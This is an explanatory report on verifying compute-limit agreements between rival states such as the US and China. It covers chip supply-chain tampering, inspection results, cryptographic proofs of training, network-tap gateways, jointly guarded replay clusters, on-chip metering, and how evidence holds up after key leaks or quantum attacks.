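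China has the same worry about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. US lawmakers had recently proposed that exported AI chips report their location. A Chinese official might consider such a feature a backdoor even if a US official called it verification.

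This shows that neither government is likely to accept the other's chips on the manufacturer's word, though it is not evidence that any particular chip contains a backdoor.

### Where a chip can go wrong

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) covers the threats from design through manufacturing. The table outlines the main stages and adds the step at which a chip gets its keys.

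| Stage | What can go wrong | Why it is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer includes a hidden function | The finished chip matches its own plans |
| Purchased components | A circuit block from another company contains a hidden function | The buyer may not be able to examine the block fully |
| Fabrication | The factory departs from the plans | The change can be tiny, and the chip can still pass ordinary tests |
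| Packaging | The package contains a different piece of silicon from the approved one | Earlier checks looked at the approved piece |
| Key provisioning | Someone copies a key or certifies a false one | Nothing is wrong with the silicon |

Ordinary industry checks usually depend on at least one company in the chip supply chain being honest. For example, a designer can compare the factory's chips with its own plans. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in design and manufacturing. If one government can direct the companies at both stages, the comparison loses most of its value.

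Ilhan and colleagues find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral authorities that could check manufacturers without exposing their trade secrets. For training claims, the most critical chips are probably those that hold signing keys or check other chips' work, so other GPUs would need less scrutiny.

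### What inspection has found

In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested whether inspectors can tell when a chip differs from its plans. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number generally means smaller features). According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one researcher changed the plans after production, rather than the chips, so that the two no longer matched. The others had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

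The researchers removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the plans. The software compared one standard cell, a small ready-made block of circuitry, at a time.

The plans contained 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, and the team found 37. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, many caused by dust and debris. Imaging an area of just one or two square millimetres took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the analysis took another two to five.

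In 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images with a method that compares the positions of tiny electrical connections in each cell. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier team had missed:

| Chip | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
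|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score depended on which cells differed from the plans. Dorschel and colleagues also compared the available cell types with one another and found that their method couldn't distinguish some pairs with different functions, five at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. A sharper microscope would reduce noise, but it wouldn't make the cell designs less alike. The researchers expect the problem to get worse in more advanced chips, though they studied only four cell libraries.

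An honest designer can remedy this by leaving out the nine problematic cell types. In a 28-nanometre test design, doing so increased area by only 0.013% and power use by only 0.022%. A verifier could make the omission of these cells a condition for accepting a chip.

Both studies assume that the chip design is trustworthy, so their methods can detect tampering by the factory but not by the designer. If a state controls both, someone else has to examine the design before any of these results become useful.

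Design-stage defences against tampering have also proved incomplete. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a competition in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to harden chip layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

Current AI chips are also far larger than the test areas. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* describes AMD's MI455X as having 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of logic silicon, made with 2- and 3-nanometre processes. The main piece of silicon in NVIDIA's older H100 covers about 814 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image it, and a hundred would need about 13 days, though imaging finer features would take longer.

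The arms-control paper *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) argues that current inspection can't confirm that millions of transistors at about 50 nanometres contain no undeclared logic. It proposes a measuring device built from simple analog parts instead of a digital chip. The results above look more encouraging, but showing that a chip matches agreed plans is easier than showing that it contains nothing undeclared. The analog parts need checks too, since someone could substitute a malicious component during production or shipping.

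### Sampling, open designs and joint production

Thorough inspection often destroys the chip. It also requires special facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device, so laboratories usually reserve it for small samples and suspicious parts, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). Faster tests give little protection against changes that don't affect a chip's normal behaviour.

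The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on how many the state has altered. If every chip has the weakness, one is enough, provided that inspectors can find it. If 1% of a large stock has it, they need 299 chips for a 95% chance of drawing an altered one. Inspection destroys the chips, so this sample would cost about $9 million at $30,000 per chip, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses for an H100. If only 10 chips in 100,000 are altered, inspectors need about 26,000 chips for the same chance, at a cost of nearly $800 million. If the state has copied a key instead of altering chips, inspectors could destroy the entire stock without finding any evidence of it.

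The inspectors also have to take the sample from the chips in the data centre, because a factory could make a clean version for them to inspect. That version would need a second set of masks, the stencils that carry a design onto silicon. SemiAnalysis puts a set at tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip, which is a small expense for a state.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests speeding up inspection by examining different layers on different copies of the chip, or by scanning only the part that holds the security functions. Scanning one square millimetre would take about a day and a half at the speed of the 28-nanometre test. But NVIDIA's leading chips lacked a separate security module when the study appeared. If a chip had one, inspectors would still have to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

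Open designs let both sides search the plans for hidden functions. The designer gives up trade secrets, though the study notes that rivals have reportedly stolen much of this information already. Someone must also show that the published design matches the physical layout. One way is to rerun the design software, which can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip and may not produce exactly the same layout twice. Chips designed for verification are still years away.

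Joint oversight of production could address fabrication, packaging and keys. Inspectors from both sides would check that the factory received the agreed files, watch for changes during production, and follow the chips through packaging until they generate their keys. Both sides would also have to prevent the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign new firmware. This would take months for every production run and could not be done for chips already in use. Replacing four million GPUs, roughly the number that NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at the same $30,000 each.

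Given these costs, joint production seems more realistic for a small number of simple verification devices than for all the world's AI chips.

### Whether a cryptographic proof escapes the problem

Cryptographic proofs have a clear advantage over attestation here because a false proof is just as hard to produce on a Huawei chip as on an NVIDIA chip, even for the state that controls the manufacturer.

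The verifier's own computer could still have a backdoor that makes it accept a false proof. This is a much smaller problem, because many kinds of proof take little computation to check, so the verifier can run the check on several computers from different manufacturers and compare the answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends the same approach for other checks, since it exposes backdoors unless they all produce the same wrong answer.

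The verifier's random choices need protection too. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, if a compromised computer leaked the audit seed early, the developer could safely cheat on every step that the seed doesn't select. The verifier can combine random numbers from several independent machines, or from dice, so that the seed remains unpredictable as long as at least one source is secret and random.

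Replay is harder to protect. To reproduce a run exactly, the verifier may need the same model of chip that the developer used, and a backdoored chip could return whatever result the developer wants. The developer could convert its code for the verifier's chips, but the results would then match only approximately. The verifier could also simulate the developer's chip in software, but an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated an overhead of around 10,000-fold, so simulating an hour of one chip's work would take more than a year.

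A cryptographic proof could avoid this trade-off, because it can include the foreign chip's exact arithmetic, rounding included, and the verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer. This may be the greatest advantage of proofs when rivals use different chips, although nobody has yet built such a proof system for a frontier training run.

Proofs help less with concerns about foreign chips. If a chip corrupts the arithmetic, the developer can't prove the affected steps and may discover the sabotage. But the chip that computes the proof can still leak the weights and the data, and a proof doesn't prevent someone from shutting the chip down remotely.

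The verifier may still need a network tap to detect undeclared work, and it matters who made the tap's chips. A tap from the developer's country might leave out some of the traffic, while one from the verifier's country might steal secrets or sabotage the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides use the same simple, open design, inspect samples and oversee production. Older manufacturing processes would make inspection easier, but a tap has to handle hundreds of gigabits per second, which is harder with simple, old chips.

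In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap removes possible hidden signals from the traffic, then hashes it. A separate device changes the timing of the hashes so nobody can use it to send secrets to the verifier. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable without processing it, let the parties observe the components they don't trust.

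This design has no single processor that both sides must trust, so Cankaya and colleagues expect it to avoid the supply-chain problem that Ilhan and colleagues describe, including flaws that nobody can repair after installation. The two sides still have to make sure that no wire bypasses the taps. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, but the data goes to a separate facility for checking, and both sides have to trust the computers there.

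## An agreement between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. Each country then has to prove its own compliance and check the other's. Neither accepts the other's legal authority, so a country that catches the other cheating can't fine it. It can stop complying too, impose sanctions or block exports, but most of these responses hurt both sides. Each country will also suspect the other's inspectors of spying, because the weights, code and data in a large AI data centre are valuable enough to steal.

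### What the two governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no such limit exists. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

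Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that major disputes over AI chips and export controls remain. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

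In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the text quoted on the programmer Willison's blog. In a passage reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they add that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

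The statement calls for tools rather than a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a complete draft treaty with commentary. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up the US lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification, but still favors the treaty over a race.

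### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 study, separates declared from undeclared computing and sets two goals for each. It covers large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. The table shows how trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs apply to each of the four goals.

| What the verifier must establish | Attestation | Proof of training | Other evidence |
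|---|---|---|---|
| Declared runs happened as described | Yes, if the verifier trusts the chips and the site | Yes | Replay |
| Declared runs obey the treaty | Yes, if an attested program runs the test | Yes, for rules that a program can check | Tests on the declared model, data and code |
| Known data centres did nothing else | Only if the chips can't run without leaving a record | No | Network taps, power measurement |
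| No hidden data centres exist | No | No | Chip tracking, inspection, satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers |

The second row is needed because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. A country might openly declare a run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and hope that nobody adds up the figures.

A proof of training covers only one run, so it can't help with the third row, but attestation could in theory. The study outlines chips that start only with approved software, which logs everything the chips do, so that the owner can't delete a record or avoid making one. Identifying models and data that the owner has disguised is still an unsolved problem.

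A country needs only one way to cheat, so the treaty is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the four checks catch violations 95%, 95%, 70% and 30% of the time, where the first is attestation and the last is detection of hidden data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre and have a 30% chance of being caught. Replacing attestation with a flawless proof would raise the first figure to 100% but would not change that 30% chance.

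### Six layers of verification

The study proposes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

1. **Security features in the AI chips.** The chips record and sign their own activity.
2. **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted log data travelling between chips, and analysts compare the logs with the declarations.
3. **Analog sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much computing took place, while trusted chips replay parts of the declared work.
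4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Staff can report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward.
5. **Interviews.** Verifiers question staff within an agreed scope and look for inconsistencies.
6. **National intelligence.** Each country spies on the other, as it does already.

The last three layers need little new technology, and governments could start using them fairly quickly. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three layers need considerable research, and according to the study, states could probably circumvent them until that research makes progress.

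According to the study, the protections in current and next-generation AI chips seem unlikely to be robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Hardware security academics told the study's researchers that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The companies also have a commercial reason to put chip speed and early release ahead of security.

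The study leaves open the possibility that existing features are secure enough. A secure version would give the most precise evidence of any layer, because every other layer has to infer from outside what a chip was doing. But TEE.fail appeared three months later, and it suggests that existing features are not yet secure enough.

### Undeclared work in known data centres

To find undeclared work, a verifier can account for the chips, much as a domestic regulator would. The study lists three warning signs: declared jobs that seem needlessly slow, chips that draw more power than those jobs require, and a detailed pattern of power use that doesn't match the jobs.

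Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that nobody has published the false-alarm rate of power-based detection. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

The treaty's limit determines how precise the measurement must be. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours a year. If the estimate is off by 5%, up to 44 million chip-hours could go unexplained. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that is enough for about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is below the treaty's limit. With 200,000 chips, a 5% error could hide a forbidden run.

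Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor or tap on each AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much easier but less precise. The most thorough network taps would also require companies to redesign the hardware that connects the chips.

### Hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. It finds that the proposals concentrate on controlling chips at monitored sites and pay less attention to finding chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that, as violations require less computing power, finding hidden computing power is the first task to become unmanageable.

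New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production as a last resort.

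Chips already in use are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked for large sites, so governments could surely locate more of them.

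The US will also learn less about China from sales records over time. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the NVIDIA H200s it is allowed to buy, because it is building its own chips.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to perform $10^{26}$ operations, which leaves time for a leak, a suspicious delivery or an informant to expose the project. They would need only 29 days for $10^{25}$ operations. A limit becomes much harder to police as it gets lower, and it will have to fall as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that no treaty can prevent a given capability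 forever by limiting computation, and presents verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities and buy time to prepare defences.

Inspectors can borrow some methods from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms, and it seals its cameras so that tampering leaves traces. The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own work.

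Large training projects also involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a government can recruit a smaller team for a secret project and watch it closely. To make reporting easier, the study suggests that staff meet verifiers regularly in person. Reporting by staff will become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

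### A gateway that hashes all traffic

Because neither country trusts the other's chips, some researchers have tried to design equipment that doesn't require either to do so. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sits where a data centre's internal network meets the outside world. Here the prover is the country that runs the data centre, and the verifier is its rival. The gateway works as follows:

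1. **Agree on random numbers.** Network packets contain fields that should be unpredictable, but anyone who chose their values could use them to send messages. Each country's device therefore commits to a random number, and then both reveal theirs. The gateway combines the two so that the result is random as long as either country was honest.
2. **Clean the packets.** A component called an active warden overwrites those fields with the agreed numbers and sets unused space to zero. It keeps a table of its changes so that connections still work.
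3. **Fix the timing.** The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry as little information as possible.
4. **Hash the contents.** A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
5. **Check the hashes.** A passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that nothing else went out. Its own device then resends the hashes with new timing, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that they haven't changed.
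6. **Ask for the data later.** The verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching traffic for examination in a secure facility.

Each country monitors the other's equipment through a piece of glass, which is much easier to inspect than a processor. In the last step, the verifier requests records at random. If the prover has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 requests have a 96% chance of revealing it, by the usual sampling formula.

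The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building unnoticed. It doesn't prevent the training itself, but it should deter a country that wants to use the model elsewhere. A country that used the model inside the building and sent out only short conclusions would need far less bandwidth. Catching that would also require power measurement or taps inside the cluster.

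The gateway also leaves a gap in verifying a training claim. The dataset enters through it and the finished weights leave through it, but the months of computation in between use only internal cables. To close this gap, the prover would have to send out commitments to its checkpoints during the run or accept taps on those cables.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers a model gives its users. A verifier that replays an answer has to tolerate small rounding differences, which could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, since it assumes the prover controls every answer. Software that gives identical results every time would remove the need for this tolerance, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published some for a large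 model in April 2026.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Its designers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other companies and researchers have run the main components at much higher speeds, so the gap looks like an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one. It seems harder to prove that the building has no other way to communicate, such as by radio, and the design leaves that to guards and inspectors.

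### A jointly guarded cluster for replay

Someone still has to examine the traffic behind the hashes, and that traffic contains everything the prover wants to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing this on a small cluster that both countries guard. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The prover controls the room and everything that leaves it, including the people, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside.

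Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. The cluster stands inside the prover's own site, and confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. Both countries install their own computers there. A check goes like this:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes it has chosen, over a link that carries light in only one direction.
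2. The prover supplies the matching data, a description of it and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each country's computer checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. Each tests whether the work obeyed the treaty.
5. The two computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both countries through equipment that removes hidden signals.

The working paper follows a single request to a language model through these steps. A training step would need a checkpoint and a batch of data instead of a request, so the files to move would be much larger.

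If the prover can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A computation that doesn't reproduce the recorded result needs investigation, because the cause could be a lie or a fault. If the two computers disagree, nothing leaves the room. The disagreement must also trigger an investigation, or the prover could block any unwelcome verdict by making its own computer disagree.

Each failure can also leak one bit of information, because the verifier's computer can deliberately cause a failure as a signal. The countries would therefore agree on a maximum number of failures. A thousand a year would leak 1,000 bits, far too few to reveal the weights of a one-terabyte model, which take up 8 trillion bits. But even one bit could reveal the answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question.

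False alarms may be a bigger political problem than leaks. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million fails because of a hardware fault, the verifier gets at least one false alarm every day. The treaty would soon collapse if each one were treated as a violation, but dismissing them all would let a cheater blame hardware faults. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, then escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown of the cluster. The countries would have to agree on these steps in advance, since they are unlikely to do so during a crisis.

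A neutral organisation could run the checks instead. Both countries might more easily believe that it wasn't spying, but it would take longer to set up and would lack their intelligence services. The study mentions a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

### Trust, secrecy and readiness

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Gateway and guarded replay |
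|---|---|---|---|
| What both countries must trust | The chip maker and whoever guards the site | The mathematics and the proof software | Optical parts that both can inspect, and the guarding of the site |
| What the verifier learns if everything works | Signed hashes | That the claim is true, plus some facts about the model's structure | Hashes, verdicts and a few bits from failures |
| What happens if the protection fails | The prover can forge reports | A false claim could pass | The prover can hide work, or the verifier can steal data |
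| Readiness in late 2026 | On sale, but not secure against a state | No system for frontier training | Parts on sale, first pilots under way |

The case for attestation is weakest between rival states. Cankaya argues that neither country will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments.

Proofs protect secrecy better than guarded replay, because the prover's data never has to enter a room with the verifier's computer. But a proof of one run still needs something like a network tap to link it to activity in the building, as in the June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a later replacement for the guarded cluster, if they mature. The taps and commitments would stay, so starting with guarded replay wouldn't waste much.

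Guarded replay could be ready sooner, although the evidence comes mostly from the people building it. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, its reply to the July statement, that it is testing network taps and recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods. That team decides what to test and publishes its results, including the failures, so its findings should be better evidence than any of the designers' estimates. Testing on one rack is also very different from verifying a site with 100,000 chips and a hostile owner.

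### New chips or equipment around the old ones

Ansari's answer to the verification problem relies more on new hardware. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and matched them to four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many, and self-regulation by industry. The mechanisms that treaties need most turned out to be the least mature. They are on-chip metering, cryptographic proofs of training and hardware that enforces the rules itself. The monitoring mechanisms show the pattern:

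| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Problem between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now | The companies answer to the government under inspection |
| Classifying workloads | Deployable now where operators cooperate | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Each government would be checking its own companies |
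| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough estimates | Can't identify AI training on its own |
| On-chip metering | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

A meter on the chip would count operations directly, and researchers have proposed three ways to build one. The simplest adapts counters that the H100 already has, but they were made for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. The second spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1% of its area. The third puts a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data. Ansari favours the existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term and the enclosed processor where more assurance is needed.

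Any of these would make the treaty's $10^{26}$ limit easier to check, because the meter would give a count rather than an estimate. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Requiring such features is practical only because chip making is concentrated in a few companies, which may no longer be true by then.

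Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to chips that rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya also doubts that counting operations is enough, since a total gives little evidence of whether a country deployed an unapproved model or used an approved one for something forbidden. That objection is strong against a treaty with many rules but weaker against a simple cap on the size of training runs, where the verifier mainly wants a trustworthy count.

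One argument for proofs over custom chips is that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept years before purpose-built chips. Proofs also run on chips that countries already own, whereas a new meter would not cover the millions of AI chips sold before it existed.

The disagreement is partly about when a treaty might come. If the two governments wanted one in 2027, they would have to rely on people, inspections and whatever equipment they could attach to existing data centres. If they had ten years to prepare, better chips and proofs would both be worth the investment. On either schedule, they would have to find undeclared chips.

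## Evidence that must last after keys or assumptions fail

Treaty inspectors would usually want an answer within days or weeks, but a court may need one many years later, after someone has stolen the keys or broken the cryptographic assumptions behind the evidence.

Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 and claims that it used only licensed data. In 2036 a publisher sues, alleging that the dataset included its books. The company still has its attestation reports, hash commitments to the dataset and checkpoints, a cryptographic proof of some training steps, and an encrypted archive of the data and checkpoints. The publisher's lawyers want to know whether the company could have fabricated all of this evidence recently.

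### What a dated log protects

Someone who obtains a chip's signing key in 2034 can sign a report that appears to come from 2026, and the signature will be valid. To guard against this, the company should put the hash of every report in a public append-only log in 2026. Independent organisations should keep copies of the log's latest hash, because by 2036 someone may be able to forge the log operator's signature too.

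The log shows that a report existed by a certain date. This makes the report trustworthy only if the company logged it before anyone could exploit the weakness, and outsiders usually know only the date the weakness became public. If the company secretly extracted the key in January 2026 and logged a forged report in March, the log would preserve the forged report as it would a real one.

A weakness can stay hidden for years. Zcash, a cryptocurrency, has a pool called Orchard that hides payments behind zero-knowledge proofs. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) disclosed a flaw that would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins without detection. It was present from May 2022 until an emergency fix in June 2026. The public ledger dates every transaction from those four years, but the dates don't help identify forgeries, because the network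 would have accepted a forged proof as valid at the time. Wilcox and colleagues think an attack was unlikely, partly because the flaw had escaped years of expert scrutiny, but cryptography alone can't settle whether one happened.

The table shows what each kind of failure would do to the company's evidence and secrets.

| Failure | Evidence logged before anyone could exploit it | New evidence | Secrets |
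|---|---|---|---|
| One machine's attestation key leaks | Holds | Worthless from that machine until it has a safe new key | An impostor may trick a key service into releasing the weights |
| A vendor's root key leaks | Holds | Worthless from all the vendor's chips until it certifies them again | The same risk, with any number of invented chips |
| A quantum computer breaks elliptic curves | Signatures and proofs hold, but elliptic-curve commitments don't | Needs new algorithms | Recorded messages become readable if elliptic curves protected their keys |
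| Someone can find two files with the same hash | Commitments hold | A developer can commit to two datasets at once | Usually safe |
| A proof system or its software is unsound | Holds, but it is hard to show that nobody knew of the flaw | Needs a repaired system | Usually safe |

### Revocation and replacement keys

When a key leaks, the vendor can revoke it by adding it to a list of keys that verifiers should reject, which stops new forgeries. But if a court in 2036 applies that year's list to reports from 2026, it will also reject genuine ones. It should instead compare each report's date in the log with the date from which the key is suspect.

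The second date can be hard to establish, because an attack like TEE.fail takes minutes and may leave no trace on the chip. A cautious court would suspect the key from the moment the company first had unsupervised access to the machine. If the company owns the data centre, that moment probably came before training began, so the log can't restore trust in any of the machine's reports.

How well replacing a key works depends on how it was stolen. AMD's chips derive a new signing key for each firmware version, so an update can replace a key stolen through a flaw in the old firmware. After a physical attack, a thief who still has access to the server could steal the replacement too.

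After a root key leaks, the vendor has to create a new root and recertify its existing chips. It needs a list of the chips' public keys from before the leak, or it might certify keys that an attacker made on a laptop. Some designs can't be repaired this way. Ansari describes an on-chip meter made of thousands of small circuits that check licences with elliptic-curve signatures. The public keys are in mask ROM, memory whose contents are permanently fixed at the factory. Changing the keys or the algorithm would mean replacing the chips.

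The company should also archive the certificates, revocation lists and expected measurements from 2026, along with the source code of the measured program. The vendor may no longer publish its share of these records in 2036, and even an authentic report is hard to interpret without them.

### A quantum computer

An elliptic-curve private key is a number $x$, and the public key is the point $xG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on the curve. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover $x$ from $xG$ on an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all sign attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys, so an attacker with such a computer could forge reports from every chip whose public key is known, without touching a server.

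In November 2024, NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* proposed deprecating the weaker versions of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallowing all of them after 2035. On that schedule, the court would examine signatures that NIST had already ruled out for new use.

RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so short keys can be broken even without a quantum computer. NIST disallowed 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, and a court should be especially wary of a training claim that relies on one.

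Hardware designers have begun to add post-quantum signatures, which should resist quantum computers. The second version of Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, supports one called ML-DSA. Vendors might be able to add such signatures to some existing chips through firmware, but they would have to do so before attackers can forge elliptic-curve signatures, because a chip already in a data centre can authenticate its new key only by signing it with the old one.

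Logging doesn't rescue every kind of evidence from a quantum computer. Some proof systems commit to a secret value $m$ with elliptic curves instead of hashes. The Pedersen commitment uses two public points, $G$ and $H$, and a random number $r$:

$$C = mG + rH$$

A quantum computer could find the number $x$ for which $H = xG$. The company could then choose any other value $m'$ and open the same commitment to it by claiming that the random number had been

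$$r' = r + \frac{m-m'}{x}$$

with the arithmetic done modulo the order of the curve's group. The 2026 log entry for $C$ would be perfectly genuine, because the cheating happens when the company opens $C$ in 2036. The company can rule this out by also logging a hash of $m$ and $r$ together in 2026.

### When a hash function weakens

Hash functions usually fail in stages. An attacker first learns to find collisions, which are pairs of files with the same hash. Finding a second file with the same hash as an existing one is much harder, because the attacker can't choose both files. For a sound hash function with $n$ bits of output, finding a collision takes about $2^{n/2}$ attempts on an ordinary computer, and matching an existing file takes about $2^n$. For SHA-256, those figures are $2^{128}$ and $2^{256}$.

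If researchers learn to find SHA-256 collisions in 2034, the company's 2026 commitment to its dataset still holds. To swap in a different dataset, the company would have to match an existing hash, which is harder than finding a collision. It could cheat only if it had known how to find collisions in 2026 and had prepared a licensed dataset and a pirated one with the same hash. New SHA-256 commitments would be unreliable, since anyone could prepare such a pair.

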